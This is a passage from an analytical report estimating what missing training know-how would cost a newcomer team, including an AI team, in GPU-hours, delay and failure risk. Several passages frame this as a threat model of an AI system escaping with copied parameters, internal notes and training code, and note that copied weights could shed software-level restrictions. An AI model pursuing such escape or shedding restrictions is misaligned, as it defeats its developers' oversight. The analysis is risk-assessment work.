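Employees using the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two figures measure different things, but they could both be roughly right. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by

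$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

which is about 2 when $f$ is 55%. The other 45% would then take up most of the remaining time. For an AI system trying to train a successor on its own, what matters is whether it can do that part at all.

METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized the assessment in a post, writing that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

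### Whether AI newcomers would lack less than human ones

An AI team would have some clear advantages over human newcomers. It would know much of the public literature from the start. When a loss diverges, agents could read all 58 of K2-Horizon's training logs, whereas a person has to guess which ones might help. Agents also write code much faster. They can work at any hour, which matters because Lablup attributed its longest manual recoveries to failures at night and at weekends. Simple retry software already provides part of that last advantage, but it can't identify an expired licence as the cause of a failure.

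An AI team could also be very large. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August 2026. More agents help with searching logs or testing machines, but less with judgement. If 11 people each have an independent 60% chance of picking the right diagnosis, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time, but 11 copies of one model that all reason alike are right only 60% of the time. Even different models may make the same mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

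The main counterargument is that agents learn what works from feedback, and getting feedback from a large run takes a lot of compute. Marin had to train for a few thousand steps to see that rebuilding the optimizer's state had not stopped its spikes. On OPT-175B, 3,000 steps took about 16 hours.

| Activity | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| All the experiments in one of Kirgis and colleagues' projects | hundreds |
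| Trying one remedy for 3,000 steps on OPT-175B | about 16,000 |
| Average work between interruptions of Llama 3 | about 51,000 |
| All the training steps of OPT-175B | about 800,000 |

An agent that improves a small model by trying hundreds of changes could not do the same with a large one. It would have to choose a few remedies well, and current evidence is weakest on whether agents can do this. Human newcomers would also be limited to a few attempts. Kirgis and colleagues compared their agents with experts who had spent months on the same questions, so their results show that agents fall short of those experts, but not that they would do worse than human beginners.

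Both kinds of newcomer would also lack the laboratories' private knowledge. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could speed up other developers. It has commercial reasons to say so, but the statement is some evidence that the unpublished knowledge is valuable. That knowledge may not concern loss spikes or broken machines.

Human newcomers may catch up during the run, since after two months they remember which nodes caused trouble and which fixes failed. An agent's underlying model normally doesn't change while it works, so the agent has to write down what it learns and reread it later. Good notes could make up for much of this difference, and copies of the agent can share them at once. However, the agents in the six-day projects kept research logs and still lost track of their instructions, which is some reason to doubt that notes would be enough.

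An AI team would probably start ahead of human newcomers in coding, reading and routine monitoring. It is uncertain whether it would also make better decisions when a run goes wrong in an unfamiliar way, because nobody seems to have published a test comparing the two.

### Models that have worked inside a laboratory

An AI system that has already helped to train models at a leading laboratory would hardly count as a newcomer. Copies of Claude with access to Anthropic's internal code and documents, for example, have diagnosed crashing jobs there. However, no such system has reached full autonomy in any measured part of the work.

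A copied model would retain this experience only to the extent that the laboratory had trained it in. Reading an internal document during a session doesn't change a model's parameters, but later training on records of such sessions, or on practice tasks built from real faults, adds some of the private know-how to the model. It is unclear how much laboratories do this. A system that also took the internal notes and training code when it escaped would need much less of this know-how in its parameters.

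Outsiders may also be unable to test the models with the most such experience. According to The Indian Express, the speedup METR measured came from unreleased models Anthropic had built over the previous six months.

Released models may also perform below their real ability. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes new measures that limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure. A human newcomer team that relied on such a model might get worse help than it would expect from the model's coding scores. A researcher who saw the model fail at pretraining work might not be able to tell whether it lacked the skill or was restricted. An AI system running on copied parameters would be free of the restriction if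 Anthropic applies it in the surrounding software, but probably not if Anthropic trained it into the model.

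## What missing know-how would cost a newcomer team

A newcomer team's mistakes either waste GPU-hours that an experienced team would have saved or leave the team without a useful model. The public records allow a rough estimate of the wasted GPU-hours but are much less help in estimating the chance of outright failure.

### A simple cost model

Idle machines, slow code and discarded steps make every unit of progress cost more, so they multiply the bill. An abandoned run or a few weeks of debugging adds to it. If an experienced team would pay $C_0$, a newcomer team pays

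$$C = C_0 \cdot \frac{E_0}{E} \cdot \frac{v_0}{v} + A$$

Here $E$ is the newcomer's effective training time (the share of elapsed time spent on steps that are kept), $v$ is its speed while the job runs, and $A$ is the sum of its one-off losses. $E_0$ and $v_0$ are the experienced team's values. Discarded steps already lower $E$, so they don't need a separate term. The formula assumes that the newcomer eventually gets a useful model.

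Discarded steps are probably the smaller part of the loss in $E$. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was rolled back 40 times. If every rollback had been as long as the longest in its phase, the team would have discarded 164,000 steps, or 36% of the 450,000 it kept, so the true share must be lower.

Debugging can cost more than either if the cluster sits idle in the meantime. A job of a million GPU-hours takes 83 days on 500 GPUs, 21 days on 2,000 and under three days on 16,000. Three idle weeks would add 25% to the bill on the smallest cluster, double it on the middle one and multiply it by nine on the largest. Teams usually rent 16,000 GPUs for much bigger jobs, but finding the bugs before the full cluster arrives still avoids paying for idle GPUs.

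### A worked case

The following example is illustrative arithmetic using figures from several runs, not a published estimate. Suppose an experienced team reaches an effective training time of 90%, as Meta did with Llama 3, and the newcomer reaches 55%, about what OPT-175B's published numbers imply. The newcomer then pays 0.90/0.55, or about 1.64, times as much.

If the newcomer also never fixes the kind of slowdown that Upstage eliminated by regrouping its 60 nodes, its bill grows by another factor of 1.27, to 2.07 times the experienced team's budget. If it also abandons one run after spending 20% of that budget on it, the total rises to 2.27 times.

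The 55% may be too pessimistic for a team with today's software. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 77.0% for a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs, which would lower the first factor to 1.17. The share was 92.3% over the last 3.4 days, after the team had made its fixes, so it must have been about 74% before that. If the job had run at 92.3% from the start, it would have finished 3.6 days sooner and saved roughly 535,000 GPU-hours.

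Much of the harm from inexperience may therefore come early in a run. But the team's improvement did not fully carry over to mid-training, the next stage, where its effective training time was 81.3% in a 69-hour run on longer texts and 86.1% in a 25-hour run on the longest texts. Because these runs were short, a single slow start would have lowered the percentage considerably.

### How the bill grows with the cluster

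A newcomer would not reach the same effective training time on every cluster, because larger clusters fail more often. Epoch AI gives a formula for this that also works when failures come about as often as checkpoints. If failures come $M$ apart on average and the job saves at intervals of $T$, it fails $e^{T/M}-1$ times on average before it completes an interval. With a downtime of $R$ added after each failure, the effective training time is

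$$E = \frac{T}{(M+R)\left(e^{T/M}-1\right)}$$

Suppose the newcomer saves every 2.2 hours and needs 3.3 hours to restart, as Lablup measured for manual recoveries. An experienced team loses 20 minutes per failure in total, close to Meta's average for Llama 3. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, this gives:

| GPUs | Time between failures | Newcomer's effective time | Experienced team's | Cost factor with slow code | Total with one abandoned run |
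|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 hours | 96% | 99.7% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 25 hours | 85% | 99% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 34% | 90% | 3.4 | 3.6 |

On 500 GPUs, slow restarts hardly matter, and most of the extra cost comes from the slow code and the abandoned run. On about 8,000 GPUs, the newcomer's effective time falls to 55%. On 16,000, the job fails before reaching its next checkpoint about half the time.

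The penalty at 16,000 GPUs is also the easiest to reduce. If the newcomer saved a checkpoint every 20 minutes and restarted in half an hour, its total would fall from 3.6 to about 1.6, even if each save stopped training for 18 seconds. The public literature describes both changes, and neither requires judgement about the model.

The table probably understates the cost of the slow code, because it uses a factor of 1.27 throughout. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a blog post based on a lecture and a conversation with a practitioner, explains why fully sharded jobs slow down as they grow. With a fixed batch, adding GPUs leaves each one less arithmetic to do, but exchanging parameters takes about as long as before, so eventually the GPUs mostly wait for the network. A straight line through Upstage's two measurements of the time per token would put the factor at 2.5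 on 2,000 GPUs and 14 on 16,000. Two points are too few to support this extrapolation, and no team would overlook a fourteenfold slowdown, but a newcomer would have to fix the problem before using a cluster of that size.

### From cost to delay

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given model, so a wasteful team can eventually match an efficient one on the same budget. If methods improve threefold a year, a team that wastes a factor $F$ is behind by

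$$D = 12 \cdot \frac{\ln F}{\ln 3}\ \text{months}$$

For the factor of 2.07, this is about eight months, and the abandoned run adds another month. The totals in the table correspond to about 5 months on 500 GPUs, 6 months on 2,000 and 14 months on 16,000.

The rate of three a year is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several estimates of it. Each implies a different delay for the factor of 2.07:

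| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year | Delay (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to pretrain 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 9 months (5 to 15) |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 2.5 times | 9 months (4 to 26) |
| Cost of running open models, without hardware gains | 3.2 times | 7 months (5 to 20) |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5 times | 9 months (4 to 21) |
| Only innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.09 times | about 8 years |

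For a team that wants to train a model, the pretraining estimate of 5 to 15 months is the most relevant. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the cost of running models because the paper is about how much research AI systems could do with a fixed supply of computing.

The eight-year figure leaves out most of the progress that large runs benefit from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains depend strongly on scale. At $10^{16}$ operations, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. OPT-175B used about 43 million times as many operations, so the 20-fold figure is a poor guide to large runs.

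A more serious problem is that progress was uneven. According to the same paper, replacing the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) with the transformer produced 72% of the gain at 2023 scales, measured in logarithms. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and amount of text. A newcomer already gets both from public code. Methods might improve by much more or much less than the long-run average over the next eight months.

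The newcomer would also have to find and use the improvements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimate of progress by identifying models that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them. The developers of such models are the most efficient in the field and don't always publish their methods. A newcomer who has to wait for those methods to become public would be further behind than the formula implies.

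### A surcharge or a threshold

All these figures are based on the assumption that a team can make up for missing know-how with more money and time. It is also possible that a team below some minimum level of know-how gets no useful model, however long it tries.

Epoch AI comes closest to defending the surcharge view, but only for hardware failures. Foreman assumes a similar view in the Argonne course, which is for people who know supercomputers but may be new to training language models at scale. Its stated goal is the best model per GPU-hour, so a mistake counts as wasted compute. Dennis's conclusion that missing tacit knowledge mostly delays weapons programmes also fits this view.

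The practitioner in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* is closer to the threshold view. The blogger asked whether training runs fail in about five ways, so that a lab that solved them all could expect smooth runs afterward. The practitioner thought that new problems would keep appearing at each scale, and that numerical precision alone could go wrong in many ways.

According to the post, for example, OpenAI at first added up GPT-4's gradients from different GPUs in FP16, which made the sums badly wrong. Once an FP16 total is large enough, adding 1 no longer changes it, because the result rounds back down. A running sum of 10,000 ones would stop at 2,048, the point up to which FP16 can represent every whole number, so the result would be about five times too small. The post puts the stopping point at 1,024, which would make the result about ten times too small.

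If each GPU added 1 to the sum in turn, a test on 1,000 GPUs would give exactly the right total, and the error would appear only on more than 2,048. Real gradients differ in size and sign, so the error is less regular and harder to recognize. The threshold view depends on faults like this, which a small test can't reveal and which let the job keep running.

The post's other examples are about mixture-of-experts models. If each expert selects the tokens that match it best from a batch, a token's route can depend on tokens that come later in the text. The model then trains with information it won't have when it generates text one token at a time. The post repeats a rumour that this made Meta's Llama 4 disappointing. It also reports that Google's Gemini 2 Pro had a related problem, in which experts left out some tokens because later tokens were a better match.

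None of this is confirmed, and the blogger admits not fully understanding why such a small leak does so much harm. Even if all three stories are true, they are weak evidence for a threshold, because OpenAI recovered from its bug and both of the other models were released. The stories do suggest that experience protects less than one might expect, since these companies had plenty of it.

The practitioner also warns against combining many efficiency improvements without a disciplined process, because each can introduce a small bias. If each of ten improvements has a 5% chance of hiding a bug, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. This makes it more doubtful that a newcomer team's missing know-how can be converted into a delay, since the team would have to adopt new methods to catch up and would risk a new bug each time.

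### When a surcharge becomes a threshold

The two views differ mainly in the chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and the team learns nothing from them, it fails $(1-p)/p$ times on average before it succeeds. In the worked case, a successful run costs 2.07 times the experienced team's budget. The total then depends on how soon the team notices that an attempt has failed:

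| Chance of success per attempt | Failures noticed after 20% of the experienced budget | Failures noticed only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 21 |
| 1% | 22 | 207 |

If each run has a 50% chance of success, the team abandons one run on average before it succeeds, as in the worked case. Even at 10%, the team spends less than four times what the experienced team does if failures show early. If failures show only when the team tests the finished model, almost no one could afford a 10% chance of success. A loss that diverges early is therefore less dangerous to a newcomer than a leak between tokens that leaves the loss curve looking normal.

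Teams learn from failures, which favours the surcharge view. They can also compare intermediate scores with those of published models, which moves them from the right-hand column towards the left. But a team that can afford only one attempt can't benefit from any of this, so for that team a 50% chance of failure is already close to a threshold.

### Runs that nobody reports

The value of $p$ for newcomers is unknown, because most public records come from runs that finished. Even a finished project may report only part of its work. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for further training of an existing model, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. Such omissions are common, but few papers state them this clearly.

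A few teams have published the changes they made during training. The Marin team says it did not plan the phases of its 8-billion-parameter run in advance, but decided on them as data and deadlines changed. The final model came from one continuous run, and the team also documented its side experiments.

LLM360, the project that trained the 65-billion-parameter K2 model, released the checkpoints from two major loss spikes. The first began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The team went back to checkpoint 160, discarding about a fifth as much training as it had done up to that point. The second spike began during the rerun, at checkpoint 186, and lasted about eight checkpoints. LLM360 also published the normal checkpoints for the same stretches, so others can compare them with the spikes.

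When Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3, it discarded training equal to about 9% of the planned run. The 20% in the worked case is therefore plausible for a team that recovers.

Runs that never recovered are much harder to find. Argonne lists its 80-billion-parameter run as failed. BigScience's early FP16 runs for BLOOM all diverged, though BLOOM itself succeeded. Neither is a clear case of a newcomer team that gave up, and the public records don't seem to contain one.

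That absence is weak evidence that newcomers succeed. Suppose every successful team publishes, and a failed team publishes with probability $q$. The share of failures among the published records is then

$$f = \frac{(1-p)\,q}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Suppose every successful team publishes, and one in ten published reports describes a failure. Those reports are consistent with a true success rate of 82% if half of the failed teams publish, or 31% if only one in twenty does.

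### Evidence that would tell the views apart

A list of all the runs that teams started would help more than further reports on runs that finished. Public supercomputing centres grant computing time before anyone knows how a run will end, so a researcher could ask what became of every large pretraining grant. The list would miss private companies but include teams that had no model to announce.

The quality of newcomers' models would also help distinguish these two possibilities. If missing know-how makes training less efficient, most of the models should be somewhat worse than their compute would predict. If a team needs a minimum level of know-how to train a useful model at all, the models should fall into two groups, one close to the prediction and the other nearly useless.

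Such a comparison would have to cover several cluster sizes, because the practitioner expects new problems at each scale. Twenty successful newcomer runs on 500 GPUs would be good evidence of how newcomers do at that size, but rather weak evidence of how they would do on 16,000.
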